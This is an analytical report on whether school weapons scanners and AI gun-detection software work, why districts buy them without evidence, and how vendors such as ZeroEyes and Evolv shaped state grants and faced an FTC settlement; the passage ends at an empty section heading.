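Attacks that a scanner deters leave no record, so a district can count almost any outcome as a success. National School Safety and Security Services' *Can School Security Technology Improve Attendance, School Climate, and Graduation Rates?*, by the consultant Kenneth Trump, lists typical sales claims, including that a district has found no firearms since it installed weapons detection. The scanner may have deterred students from bringing guns, but it may also have missed the guns, students may have used another door, or nobody may have been bringing guns in the first place. If a district did find a gun, it would probably credit the scanner for that too.

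Louis Klarevas, who studies mass shootings and contributed to the Columbia research, doubts that deterrence is strong. He told Columbia Magazine that attackers don't often choose a target because it looks vulnerable. Most have a grievance against a particular place or group and go there whatever its defences. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from people who went ahead with an attack, so it leaves out anyone put off by a locked door or a guard.

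Schools with more trouble also tend to buy more security, and buyers differ from other schools in other ways too. Schools that mainly serve minority students, and urban schools in poorer areas, are more likely to add guards and metal detectors even after researchers account for violent crime, according to *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics*. A statistician can adjust for income and location, but it is much harder to adjust for a principal's private worry about a particular group of students.

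The timing of purchases also makes it hard to tell whether equipment works. Districts across the country drew up plans for new gates, cameras and detectors in the weeks after the August 2025 attack on the Catholic school in Minneapolis. Riedman notes that shootings peaked when attention to school security and investment in it were highest, and fell as federal grants and multi-year contracts were ending. It is more likely that shootings lead to spending than that security equipment causes shootings. But if districts buy when violence is unusually high, violence will probably fall afterwards even if the equipment does nothing, and the equipment will look effective.

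### Who has the data

Vendors often know more about how their products perform than their customers do. Gaggle's reviewers see alerts from every district that uses the software, while each district sees only its own. Kenneth Trump writes that many of the statistics behind claims of effectiveness come from the companies selling the products. He advises schools for a living, so he competes for some of the same money, but a buyer can easily check his complaint by asking who ran the study and who paid for it.

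Public agencies also hold back results. Eric Adams, then New York's mayor, called the subway pilot "very impressive" in late August 2024, but the police released no figures until October, after City & State had asked several times. Their four-sentence statement omitted how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Without those numbers, nobody outside the police can work out how much officer time and rider delay it took to find 12 knives.

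Selective publicity can distort the evidence even when vendors let schools test their products and publish the results. If ten districts try a scanner and only the three that liked it announce their results, everyone else will see three successes and no failures. Nothing above shows that vendors forbid testing or publication, and some districts can do both. Hempfield's superintendent in Pennsylvania said publicly that the Wi-Fi weapons detector had fallen well short of its target. A district can also check its contract for such restrictions before signing.

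### What researchers can test anyway

The most direct way to test a detector is to plant weapons, though this measures only technical performance. Testers carry disabled guns and knives past it in bags and under clothing, on ordinary mornings and at the school's usual sensitivity setting. The rarity of real weapons doesn't limit this test, because the testers decide how many weapons to carry through. It still takes many attempts. A scanner that catches all of 100 planted guns could easily have a true miss rate of 3%, and the testers would need about 300 catches in a row to be fairly sure that it misses fewer than 1%.

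Alarm logs are cheaper because schools can collect them from products they already own. A useful log records what set off each alarm, what staff found, how long it took and whom they called. It matters whom staff called because, at Kenwood High School, an alert led police to handcuff a student even though it had been cancelled. Logs can also correct a buyer's idea of what a product is for. For example, Kenneth Trump says company records show that staff overwhelmingly use panic buttons for everyday incidents rather than active shooters. However, a log cannot include the weapons that a scanner missed.

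A district can learn how scanners affect students by staggering its purchases. If it has 40 schools and can afford scanners for ten a year, it can draw lots to decide which schools go first. In the first year, it can compare the ten schools that have scanners with the thirty that don't, and the two groups will otherwise differ only by chance. The Columbia protocol argues that randomised trials of school security would be unethical or take too long. A trial would take too long if it had to count shootings. But the ethical objection is weaker when the product is unproven and the district can't install it everywhere at once, because some schools will have to wait anyway.

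Branas has run randomised trials on gun violence. In Philadelphia, his team worked with the city and local charities to turn hundreds of vacant lots into parks, and gun crime in those areas fell by nearly 40%. The trials could detect this drop because shootings there were frequent enough for a change to be measurable.

School researchers can get closer to those conditions by measuring something more common than shootings. If an outcome occurs in one school in ten each year, they need only about 470 schools per group to detect a halving, according to the formula. They could count weapons found at the door, but a low count could mean either deterrence or missed weapons, as with the searches in Los Angeles. Anonymous surveys that ask students whether they carried a weapon, like the one in the Miami study, are easier to interpret.

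### The national case-control study

Branas and Rajan's case-control study needs far fewer schools than a trial, because half of its schools have had a shooting. UC Davis Health (2024) describes an earlier study that compared 150 U.S. places that had active shootings with 150 similar places that did not. Reeping, one of the researchers, said that "for a long time, people didn't think this work could be done."

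The calculation compares the odds of having a metal detector in schools that had shootings and schools that did not. In an invented example, 20 of 324 schools with shootings had detectors, as did 40 of 324 schools without shootings. The odds are 20 to 304 in the first group and 40 to 284 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.47. Because shootings are rare, this means schools with detectors had a little under half the risk of a shooting that other schools had, provided the two groups were otherwise alike.

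Branas and Rajan's team tried to compare similar schools by matching each school that had a shooting with a randomly chosen school in the same state, at the same level and in a similar urban or non-urban area. They left out accidental shots, suicides in which nobody else was a target, and shootings on school buses. For both schools in each pair, they recorded which of 27 security measures were in place in the school year before the shooting, so equipment that a school bought in response would not count. They used safety plans and student handbooks, and checked old Google Street View images for outdoor cameras and barriers.

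Those records can be inaccurate. A safety plan may list metal detectors that staff rarely switch on, as at the high school in Newport News. Such errors would tend to make a useful measure look less useful than it is.

Even if none of the 27 measures mattered, one or two would probably appear to by chance, so the team planned a statistical correction. Syfrah's *NCT05552716*, a copy of the study's registry entry, lists 648 schools and a completion date of January 2025.

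Columbia Magazine described the team's early results in 2026, and they are more favourable to metal detectors than the team's overall verdict on school security suggests. Only a handful of the 27 measures were linked to a lower risk of a shooting, most notably metal detectors. Rajan called the benefits "so subtle" that further studies would be needed to understand them. The metal detector result fits the Miami finding that random searches reduced weapon carrying, but the magazine gave no effect sizes, and the first papers were not due until later that year.

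Schools with police officers had a higher risk of shootings, but the researchers warn against concluding that officers cause them. Areas with a strong gun culture may be more likely both to station police in schools and to have students with guns at home. The same caution applies to metal detectors, since schools that use them may also differ from other schools in ways that the matching did not account for.

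The study will also provide little evidence about uncommon measures. About 2% of its schools, roughly 13 of the 648, arm teachers. If arming teachers halved the risk, about four of those schools should be in the group with shootings and nine in the other, but chance alone could easily produce that split. The team did not examine whether any measure reduces casualties once a shooting has begun. Branas says other researchers could do so when the database becomes public, although according to the registry entry, the team will not share data on individual schools.

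## Why do school officials buy without proof?

Many districts are buying newer security products even though studies of them may not appear for years. The lack of research can't explain this by itself, because officials without proof could also choose not to buy. Researchers learn about the pressure to buy partly from interviews, in which officials may give the reasons that sound best. The rest of the evidence comes mainly from records of spending and equipment, which show what schools bought but not why.

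### Fear after a shooting

*It's Better to Overreact* (Madfis, 2015) is the most detailed account of how fear affects officials. Madfis interviewed 65 people connected with 20 public schools in nine north-eastern states: 26 administrators, 16 police and security officers, 13 teachers and 10 counsellors. The schools were in mostly white, middle-class or affluent suburbs, chosen because they resemble the communities where rampage attacks have happened and because heavy security was new to them.

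Nearly all of these people described the 1999 Columbine massacre as a turning point, and many believed a similar attack could happen anywhere. One principal said 99% of the time a threat is nothing, "but you only have to be wrong once". Officials often justified cameras and police officers as protection against a massacre, although most misbehaviour at their schools was far less serious.

Madfis argues that school officials greatly exaggerated the risk, and cites an estimate that any given school can expect a student homicide about once in 6,000 years. This is a fair reply to a principal worried about one school, but a weaker one to officials responsible for many. By the same estimate, a state with 2,000 schools would have a student homicide about every three years, so a governor can reasonably expect one even though a principal will almost certainly never see one.

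The interviews are good evidence that fear shapes how officials talk about security, but weaker evidence that it makes them buy particular products, because Madfis did not compare officials who bought equipment with those who declined it.

Spending records fill part of that gap. Using national data on district finances, Levine and McKnight found that districts spend more on "support services" after any type of school shooting, and more in every category after indiscriminate attacks with several deaths. Yang and Gopalan (2023) found that affected districts also raise capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment, and borrow to pay for it. The debt remains after their extra spending on student support fades. But support services include counselling as well as security, and capital spending can include a new roof. These districts also had shootings of their own, so their accounts are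 weak evidence of how districts respond when officials only see a shooting on the news.

Politicians respond to shootings elsewhere. State lawmakers proposed 266 bills or resolutions on school safety between the February 2018 attack in Parkland, Florida, and that August, according to *Schools Are Spending Millions on Safety* (Blad, 2018). They enacted 31 of the bills, and 12 provided new money, often for physical security and school police.

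However, fear of a massacre does not explain which schools have metal detectors. Madfis notes that rampage attacks happen almost exclusively in smaller, homogeneous communities, but metal detectors are concentrated elsewhere, in schools with many poor or minority students. Crime does not fully explain this pattern. Aaron Kupchik and Geoff Ward found it in nationally representative data, as Education Week (2011) reported, and *Students, Security, and Race* (Nance, 2013) found the same for strict security more broadly.

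These studies are the best quantitative evidence on who adopts security measures, and they suggest that both news events and officials' assumptions about their own students matter. The findings could also reflect dangers that crime figures miss. Either way, a theory of purchasing based only on Columbine would wrongly predict which schools buy metal detectors.

### Pressure from parents, students and staff

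Hanover Research's *K-12 School Security* (2018) draws on interviews with 14 district administrators in April 2018, two months after the Parkland school shooting. Several said that parents had become more alarmed. One rural official recalled demands for an armed guard at every door of every building, which the district could not staff. Another said that people had complained a year earlier when the district tried to make visitors buzz in at the door, but were glad of it after Parkland.

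The second story suggests that parents sometimes remove an obstacle rather than force a purchase. Rural districts in particular saw parents' concern as long-awaited permission to upgrade. An official who already wanted equipment might therefore cite pressure from parents afterwards. The 14 interviews, held so soon after a massacre, can't show how common either pattern is.

Parents' fear also fades. Gallup polls that Madfis cites found that 55% of parents worried about their children's safety at school shortly after Columbine, compared with 26% in 2009. Most of the policies schools adopted in between stayed in place. Parental pressure probably explains the timing of districts' purchases better than it explains why they keep what they bought.

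*School Stakeholders' Acceptance of School Security Technologies*, a study presented in April 2026 at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), may help answer the second question. It examined how students, teachers and administrators at four high schools in one suburban district viewed their schools' security technology. Participants raised several concerns about the technology, but were generally willing to accept its shortcomings and wanted the schools to keep or expand it.

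People at these schools knew of problems and still wanted more, which suggests that bad experiences may not correct the market. But the district may not be typical, and people who live with a security system may accept it because they see no alternative. They may also have thought that the benefits outweighed the problems, in which case their support was not irrational.

### Legal liability

The evidence that fear of lawsuits drives purchases is weak. Security Magazine, a trade publication, says this fear motivates some districts, which might see tighter security as legal protection if one student injures another with a weapon. The claim is plausible, but the magazine did not measure it.

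Equipment can also create new grounds for blame, because a school that owns it can be faulted for operating it badly. In April 2024 a student in Dallas walked through the metal detectors at a school entrance and later shot a classmate in the thigh. School police attributed the failure to "human error", according to *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026). Kenneth Trump, the security consultant, who also testifies as an expert witness in trials over school shootings, told Blad that the key issue is whether staff operate the systems properly.

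A better test would compare purchases in states where families can easily sue a school district with purchases in states where the law protects districts. If liability matters much, districts that are easier to sue should buy more, other things being equal.

### Grants that pay only for equipment

A restricted grant can lead an official to buy equipment without good evidence that it works. Suppose a district receives $50,000 that it can spend only on equipment. The official can't use the money to hire a counsellor, so the choice is between a scanner and nothing. A scanner with a small chance of helping may look better than returning the money. If the grant has a deadline, a district that waits too long for better evidence loses the money.

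Blad reported that district leaders told researchers at a 2018 conference that they can come under great political pressure to accept grants for narrow purposes such as fortifying entrances. That year Congress passed the STOP School Violence Act, which provided about $1 billion over ten years. The money could pay for locks and metal detectors, and also for training people to recognise threats. Congress moved $75 million into the programme from a fund for school-safety research, which might have helped districts decide what to buy.

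Columbia Magazine reports that Pennsylvania, Michigan and Virginia approved millions of dollars for "hardening", the industry's term for making buildings harder to attack. Most other states left the cost to local communities, where districts have to weigh security upgrades against counselling, sports and music. Vendors also lobby for grants, including one in Kansas.

Restricted grants almost certainly affect what districts buy, because they make some choices free and others expensive. It is less clear how many purchases they cause, since some districts would have bought the same equipment with their own money. The study of Virginia's equipment grants could help estimate this, as well as the effect on safety. If schools that just missed the cut-off mostly bought the equipment anyway, the grants saved recipients money but did little to change their decisions. The argument about deadlines is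 based on how such grants work rather than on a measured effect.

### State mandates

A mandate takes the decision away from the district. In 2026, three state legislatures had bills before them that would have required weapons detection in every public school.

Georgia came closest, with a bill from Chuck Efstration, the Republican majority leader in the state House, that would have covered every main entrance to school buildings, including elementary schools, from January 2028. Efstration represents the area around Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in September 2024. The House passed the bill by 151 votes to 11, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia bills*. A Senate committee approved an amended version, but the Senate tabled the bill on 31 March and it died two days later, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026).

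Much of the debate was about money. The bill set aside none (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *School safety bills scarce in 2nd Ga. legislative session since Apalachee shooting*, 2026), and a single detection system can cost $10,000 or more. Efstration suggested that schools use their annual state security grants of roughly $50,000 each, but many districts already spend those on police officers. House budget writers proposed borrowing another $50 million for grants. Bryce Berry, a Democratic representative and public-school teacher, called the bill "another unfunded mandate" during the debate (WSB-TV, 2026). Some Democrats voted for it anyway, calling it a first step.

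Supporters had some local evidence. Atlanta's school police chief told the Associated Press that the district found 32 guns in the year before it installed new scanners in 2021, and four so far in the current school year (*Georgia could become the first state with weapons detection*, 2026). The number may have dropped because the scanners deterred people from bringing guns or because they missed some, and the count for the current year was incomplete.

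Apalachee students also testified in tears, and one said that the rifle "would have never reached our hallways" if the school had had detectors. She may be right about that day, and few legislators would want to respond by telling her how rare school shootings are. But the state had to decide whether detectors at every school, including elementary schools, were the best use of the money.

The South Carolina General Assembly's *Weapons Detector Systems in Schools Act* (2024) would have required not only detectors but also trained staff to screen everyone entering a public school or its sports venues. Anyone who tried to enter while refusing a scan could have faced up to 30 days in jail. Representatives introduced the bill in January 2025 and sent it to the House education committee. In June 2026, LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H3236* (2025) still listed no progress beyond the introduction.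 A separate bill in the General Assembly proposed a committee to study the costs and benefits of detectors before the state required them.

A Rhode Island bill introduced in February 2026 would have covered every public entrance to school buildings and gymnasiums, as well as off-campus sites where a school took part in an event. On 17 March, a House committee recommended holding the bill for further study, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *HB 7898* (2026).

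These bills therefore can't explain purchases that districts have already made, although districts may buy early if they expect a mandate. Vendors can also use a failed bill to promote their products. After Georgia's bill failed, Xtract One, a detector company, reminded districts in *Georgia's School Safety Funding Is Available Regardless of Failed Legislation* that state grants could still pay for its kind of product. This advertisement doesn't show that any district took the advice.

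### Imitation and legitimacy

Administrators told Hanover Research that they consult other districts and local police when they choose new security equipment. This can be sensible, because a neighbouring district may know which scanner breaks down or which company answers the phone. But it probably doesn't know whether the scanner prevents shootings, for the same reasons nobody else knows.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike even when this does not make them more efficient. The first is coercion by governments and funders, such as a state that requires detectors or pays only for them. The second is imitation, which they expected to be strongest when an organisation has unclear goals or poorly understands the technology it needs. The third is that professionals with the same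 training and networks come to share ideas about what a proper organisation does. In school security, for example, national associations and consultants advise many districts at once.

The theory fits, but districts might buy the same products for other reasons. They may all have seen the same shooting on television, received the same grant, or learned from good results. To tell imitation from learning, a researcher would need to know the order in which districts bought a product and what each knew about how well it worked. If districts copy neighbours with bad or unknown results as readily as those with good results, they are imitating rather than learning.

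John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt some structures because outsiders regard them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. These structures may not help with the work and can even hinder it. Organisations therefore keep them somewhat separate from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid inspecting the results too closely.

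Efstration's main argument for the Georgia bill was partly about legitimacy. He noted that people walk through weapons detection at courthouses and said students and teachers deserve similar security. Timothy Servoss, a psychologist who studies school security, told Blad that when a school adds security there is "an implicit celebration of that being a good thing", often without evidence that it helps.

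Decoupling would also explain why a Virginia high school owned metal detectors but rarely switched them on, and why officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, believe their monitoring software saves lives but don't measure whether it does. But the school may simply have wanted to avoid queues at the door, and the Owasso officials may have wanted to avoid the cost of an evaluation. The theory fits these cases well, but they don't prove that legitimacy was the motive.

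### Blame avoidance

An official who fears blame may choose the option that will be easiest to defend after a disaster, even if another would do more to prevent one. Samantha Viano, who leads the Virginia grant study, told Education Week (2024) that when someone tells officials a product could prevent a shooting and that they will be responsible if they don't buy it, "it's very hard for them at that moment to say no".

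Many public managers admit to making defensive decisions, in which they protect themselves by passing over the option they think is best for their organisation. In *C.Y.A.* (2019), Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a public administration. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive. The true share could be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit. The survey was not about schools or security, so it shows that the motive is common among public managers, but not that it explains any scanner purchase.

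A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows how the motive could lead an official to buy a product that does nothing. The official gains by buying whenever

p × (blame without it − blame with it) > the official's own cost

Here p is the chance of an attack in a given year, which is the same with or without the product because the product is useless. The burden on the official might be some paperwork and a few complaints about queues. It excludes the purchase price, which the district pays.

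If each school has a student homicide once in 6,000 years on average, a superintendent with 40 schools faces a yearly chance, p, of 40/6,000, or 1 in 150. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the blame after a death would damage the superintendent's career by the equivalent of $1 million if the schools had no scanners and $400,000 if they did. Buying scanners is then worth $600,000 / 150, or $4,000 a year, to the superintendent. A superintendent who thinks attacks are ten times as likely would put the value at $40,000 a year.

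If the scanners work and halve the number of deaths, the superintendent's gain rises only to about $5,300. Three-quarters of that personal benefit comes from having bought something, whether or not it works, while students gain nothing from a useless scanner.

These incentives give an official little reason to ask for a good test. A bad result might even leave the official worse off, because people could blame them for relying on a product known to fail. Making failures and false alarms public could help, because it increases the blame an official can expect with the product. Once that exceeds the blame they can expect without it, the official does better by refusing to buy.

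Evolv, a scanner company, settled with the Federal Trade Commission over its marketing, without admitting wrongdoing, and offered to let 65 school districts end their contracts early. The company later reported that five accepted (Blad gives both figures). This fits blame avoidance, because an official who removed a scanner shortly before a shooting would be easy to blame. But the other 60 districts may have been satisfied with their scanners or had nothing ready to replace them.

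### When buying without proof is reasonable

Officials can reply that they have to act under uncertainty. A school shooting is catastrophic, so even a small chance of preventing one may justify a cheap product, and an official who waits for a controlled study may wait for an entire career. This reply is often right. It depends on the numbers, though:

yearly benefit = chance of the harm × chance that the product works × share of harm it then prevents × value of preventing the harm

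Suppose a community would pay $10 million to prevent one death. At a rate of one student homicide per school every 6,000 years, preventing all of them would be worth about $1,700 a year to a single school. If a product has an even chance of working and would halve the deaths if it did, the benefit falls to about $420 a year. New classroom locks that cost $4,000 and last ten years, or $400 a year, would just about be worth buying.

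A $10,000 scanner that lasts ten years would cost $1,000 a year. Paying one employee $25 an hour to run it for an hour each school morning adds $4,500, bringing the total to $5,500 a year, about thirteen times the benefit. The benefit estimate leaves out injuries and trauma, which could multiply it several times, and some schools face much more danger than average. A scanner could easily be worth the money at a high school where staff regularly find guns, but buying one for every elementary school in a state is much harder to justify.

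The reply that "it might help" is weakest when the purchase price leaves out most of the cost. Kenneth Trump told Blad that states may pay for the first purchase but overlook software contracts, maintenance and staff. The reply also fails when the product can do serious harm, as when a false alarm sends armed police to a teenager, because a useless product is then worse than nothing.

The argument from catastrophic stakes applies equally to scanners, gun-detecting cameras, drones and any future product, and no district can afford them all. The stakes give officials a reason to act against shootings, but not a reason to prefer one product over another, or over hiring another counsellor. To choose, they need some evidence about which is likely to help most.

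Uncertainty also excuses a first purchase better than a renewal. A district can reasonably sign a one-year contract if it spends the year planting test weapons and logging alarms. If it checks nothing that year and then renews for four more, it has chosen not to find out how well the system works.

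## How do vendors shape what schools buy?

Rita Bishop, a former superintendent in Roanoke, Virginia, said that at least six vendors called within 48 hours of every school shooting (Katersky, Simpson and Bruggeman, 2025, *Bunkers, AI and attack drones*). Vendors have more influence when they help write the law that funds a product or the tender that describes it, because a superintendent can hang up on a sales call. The best-documented cases involve two vendors, ZeroEyes and Evolv. Journalists investigated these companies because something seemed wrong, so the cases show what vendors can do but not how often they do it.

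### The Kansas gun-detection grant

ZeroEyes sells gun-detecting software for a school's existing cameras. Former police officers and military veterans at the company check each alert before passing it on. In February 2024 its chief strategy officer, Kieran Carroll, presented the software to a Kansas House committee. He said that covering two dozen cameras in each of 1,300 school buildings would cost the state $8.5 million a year (Carpenter, 2025, *Kansas looking at three bidders for $10 million contract*). That is about $6,500 per building.

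Adam Thomas, a Republican representative, then proposed funding that named ZeroEyes. The final version offered up to $5 million in grants and dropped the name, but kept a list of criteria that ZeroEyes had promoted to legislators. Lieb and Hanna (2024) reported in *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* that the software needed a patent, a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology, customers in at least 30 states, and the ability to recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm. Only ZeroEyes met all the criteria. Its competitor Omnilert was in hundreds of schools but not in 30 states, and was still waiting for its patent and designation.

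The criteria that Lieb and Hanna list don't include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so a product could meet them all and still miss many of the guns that pass in front of a camera. ZeroEyes' website also advertises that its software can analyse more than 36,000 images a second, according to HPPR's *Kobach opens up funding for AI gun detection software* (2026), but that speed doesn't show how accurately the software detects guns.

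Kristey Williams, who chaired the committee, argued that student safety was too urgent for the usual bidding process. ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo said the company was not paying legislators to write it into bills, and that legislators who wrote it in were choosing a vetted technology. Jason Stoddard, who runs school safety for a Maryland district and chairs a national council of safety directors, called the technology "absolutely wonderful" but said it was probably not the priority for 95% of schools.

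In May 2024 Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the criteria but kept the $5 million for general school safety grants. She said the wording would have turned the programme "into a no-bid contract", according to Insurance Journal, and that schools should be free to spend the money on communications systems or security staff.

The legislature tried again in 2025. The Senate cut $7 million for a firearm-detection programme from the budget, but a conference committee of both chambers then put in $10 million (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Office of the Attorney General*, 2025). Kelly signed the budget. Pat Pettey, a Democratic senator, said the legislature had dropped the general school-security grants at the same time.

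Three companies, including ZeroEyes, submitted bids that October. The programme that the attorney general, Kris Kobach, opened in January 2026 paid for ZeroEyes' software, according to *Kansas launches 'Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Program' for public schools* (Albright, 2026). The state had not published the bids' financial terms by late November 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether ZeroEyes had made the best offer.

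ZeroEyes faced competition this time, but only from other bidders for a gun-detection contract. After the 2024 veto, a district could use its state grant for radios or guards. By late 2025, Pettey said, districts had no option except the gun-detection programme. ZeroEyes' lobbying may therefore have influenced the type of product Kansas funded more than its choice of supplier, although legislators might have wanted gun detection anyway.

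Under the current rules in the Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program*, a school district can receive up to $500,000, first come, first served. The state reserves $2.5 million for each of its four congressional districts. The school and the state's chosen vendor then prepare an invoice, and a school that misses the deadline loses its grant to the next one on the waiting list. These rules favor schools that apply quickly over schools in greater danger. One recipient, Goessel, has about 285 students on two campuses, according to MyChesCo's *ZeroEyes Expands School Security Reach With Kansas Grant*.

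At the price Carroll quoted in 2024, $10 million would cover about 60% of the 1,300 buildings for two years. The legislature called the money one-time funding and limited its use to two years. Districts that want to keep the software after that may have to pay for it themselves.

### Missouri and other states

Missouri's legislature approved $2.5 million in matching grants in May 2024, with looser criteria that still fitted ZeroEyes. Governor Mike Parson vetoed the grants in June, writing that the budget item "appears to describe a specific vendor's platform", according to ABC News' *Missouri governor vetoes school safety initiative to fund gun-detection surveillance systems*. Parson also wanted to cut spending and struck out 172 other budget items the same day, so he might have vetoed the grants even if the wording had been neutral.

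Similar wording became law elsewhere. Michigan and Utah passed laws in 2023 that required the anti-terrorism designation. Lieb and Hanna found that ZeroEyes also appeared to be the only company that qualified under bills passed in Florida and Iowa in 2024. Iowa's legislators gave competitors until July 2025 to obtain the designation. Legislators in Colorado and Wisconsin amended their bills to remove the requirement.

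Omnilert praised the Kansas veto for preserving competition. In Wisconsin, however, it lobbied for a $4 million grant bill that named no vendor, according to WPR's *Wisconsin bill would give schools grants for gun detection software*. Vendors have good reason to expose a law that shuts them out but little reason to ask whether schools need gun detection at all, so legislators who hear mainly from vendors may thoroughly debate whether a bill is fair to competitors and barely discuss whether schools need the software.

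### What Evolv claimed and what testers found

In 2021 Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said that the company's scanner had digital signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives" (quoted in BBC News' *US regulator says AI scanner 'deceived' users after BBC story*). Asked at an investor conference in 2022 whether the scanner would have stopped the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, George replied that it would find any weapon carried through it: "We won't miss it." But The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools* (2023) points out that the attacker started shooting before he entered the building.

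Evolv later softened its advertising. On its website, the company promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" that November and "safer zones" a year later, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group.

By then Evolv had a test result that contradicted the strongest claims. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) at the University of Southern Mississippi tested the scanner in 2021 and gave it 2.84 out of 3 in a public report. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* revealed that a second, private report gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it had missed in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. With so few attempts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, but even at 25% the scanner would fall far short of detecting every large knife.

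The overall score could be high because it averaged many different criteria. According to *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, by the surveillance-industry research group IPVM, these criteria gave far more weight to features such as working lights than to finding weapons. IPVM obtained emails and drafts showing that Evolv had paid for the test, drafted the criteria and gone through at least 14 versions of the report. In one version, an Evolv employee had deleted the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives.

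NCS4 replied that Evolv's tracked changes were only feedback and that it had not altered any individual rating. It also said its reports are "not research output or a validation of capabilities". Evolv had nevertheless advertised the results as "third party validation" from a "fully independent" tester. In its defence, the company said that publishing weaknesses would help attackers, and that customers could read the private report if they signed a non-disclosure agreement.

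The security argument has some merit, because a student who knew which knives the scanner missed could bring one. But Evolv could have done what BBC News did and published the overall miss rate without naming the knives.

### The stabbing in Utica

Utica, New York, bought Evolv scanners for 13 schools in 2022 for about $3.7 million. At a parents' evening that October, a law enforcement officer walked through one twice with a service revolver without setting off an alarm, according to The Intercept. On 31 October, a student carried a hunting knife through a scanner at Proctor High School and stabbed a schoolmate, Ehni Ler Htoo. The FTC's complaint cites this stabbing and lists the knife as seven inches long, while BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* lists it as more than nine.

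It is unclear how much Evolv had told the district. Brian Nolan, who became acting superintendent ten days before the stabbing, told WIBX 950 that the company had clearly said at the start that the scanner was not designed to detect knives. Nolan said the previous superintendent still told the school board that the scanner would stop all weapons, and the board approved the purchase. Yet Nolan later complained to The Intercept that Evolv wouldn't say which knives its scanner could detect.

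If the first account is right, the board voted on a promise that resembled Evolv's advertising more than the company's private warning. A vendor can be candid with a district's staff and still benefit when the board believes the advertising.

Htoo sued Evolv, the school district and the city. Htoo also blames poor training and alleges that staff did not follow Evolv's instructions, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). Evolv broadly denies the allegations.

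New York State reimbursed 93% of the purchase, according to Nolan, which left Utica to pay about $260,000. Replacing the high-school scanners cost another $250,000, almost as much as the district's share of the entire original system. Nolan told BBC News that the district couldn't afford to replace the others. In 2025 several Utica schools were still using the original scanners.

### The FTC settlement

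In its November 2024 complaint, the FTC made two main accusations against Evolv. The company had advertised without adequate support that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors, and it had misled customers about the NCS4 test. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity.

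Evolv settled without paying a fine. A court order entered on 5 December bars the company from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Under the terms set out in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), schools could cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added more scanners after using the first ones for over 45 days.

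Eligible customers had 60 days to cancel through an online form. Those who did would owe no future fees but get no refund. The FTC could hardly have gone further, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency cannot obtain refunds under the law it used here. Ferguson thought that even the right to cancel was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought it went too far.

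Evolv (2024) replied that the case was about past marketing language and that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is hard to reconcile with the FTC's allegation that the scanner did not reliably detect guns. But Evolv is right that the settlement contains no finding that the scanner fails, and no court tested either side's evidence. The company also pointed out that the right to cancel covered only 237 of its 5,323 installed scanners, about 4%.

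### Why did most districts stay?

Only five of the 65 eligible customers, with 24 scanners among them, asked to cancel, according to Evolv (2025). Four others had bought a total of ten more scanners since the settlement. This is more striking because the FTC had excluded districts that tried the scanner before buying it or later bought more, and those were probably the happiest customers.

Many districts may simply have been satisfied with Evolv's scanners. For *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman interviewed school security directors who praised them. Lawrence Fernandez of the Madera district had law enforcement professionals carry "every weapon imaginable" through a scanner and said it worked. The article disclosed that an investment fund affiliated with its publisher had bet on Evolv's shares, which gave the fund an interest in good news. The directors' satisfaction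 still seems real, but much of it concerns things they can see, such as speed and a screen that shows where to search.

Past spending could also have influenced the decision, although there is no direct evidence that it did. Money that cannot be recovered, known as a sunk cost, should not in principle affect what a district does next, but officials may keep a product because cancelling it would look like admitting waste. Leaving the contracts would also have saved money. In mid-2024 Evolv expected another $10.5 million in revenue from them, an average of about $160,000 per customer, although customers may already have paid some of it.

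The lack of a ready replacement probably mattered more. A district that cancelled would have to buy metal detectors and find staff to run them, or leave its doors unscreened. Even the five customers that cancelled all asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. Staying was also easier because the notice told customers they could keep their contracts by doing nothing.

That 60 customers stayed is therefore weak evidence that the scanners work, and better evidence that most districts preferred keeping the scanners to replacing them mid-contract. Renewals will be more informative, because districts will then have to commit new money.

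In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) wrote that the multi-year contracts gave schools no right to cancel, and that without the settlement Evolv could have collected every remaining fee. A long contract protects a vendor's income after bad news, such as a failed test or a federal complaint. Even so, Baltimore's school system signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024 while the FTC was still investigating, according to Government Technology. Evolv told Katersky and colleagues that it had added more than three dozen school districts in 2025.

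### Writing the tender in Louisville

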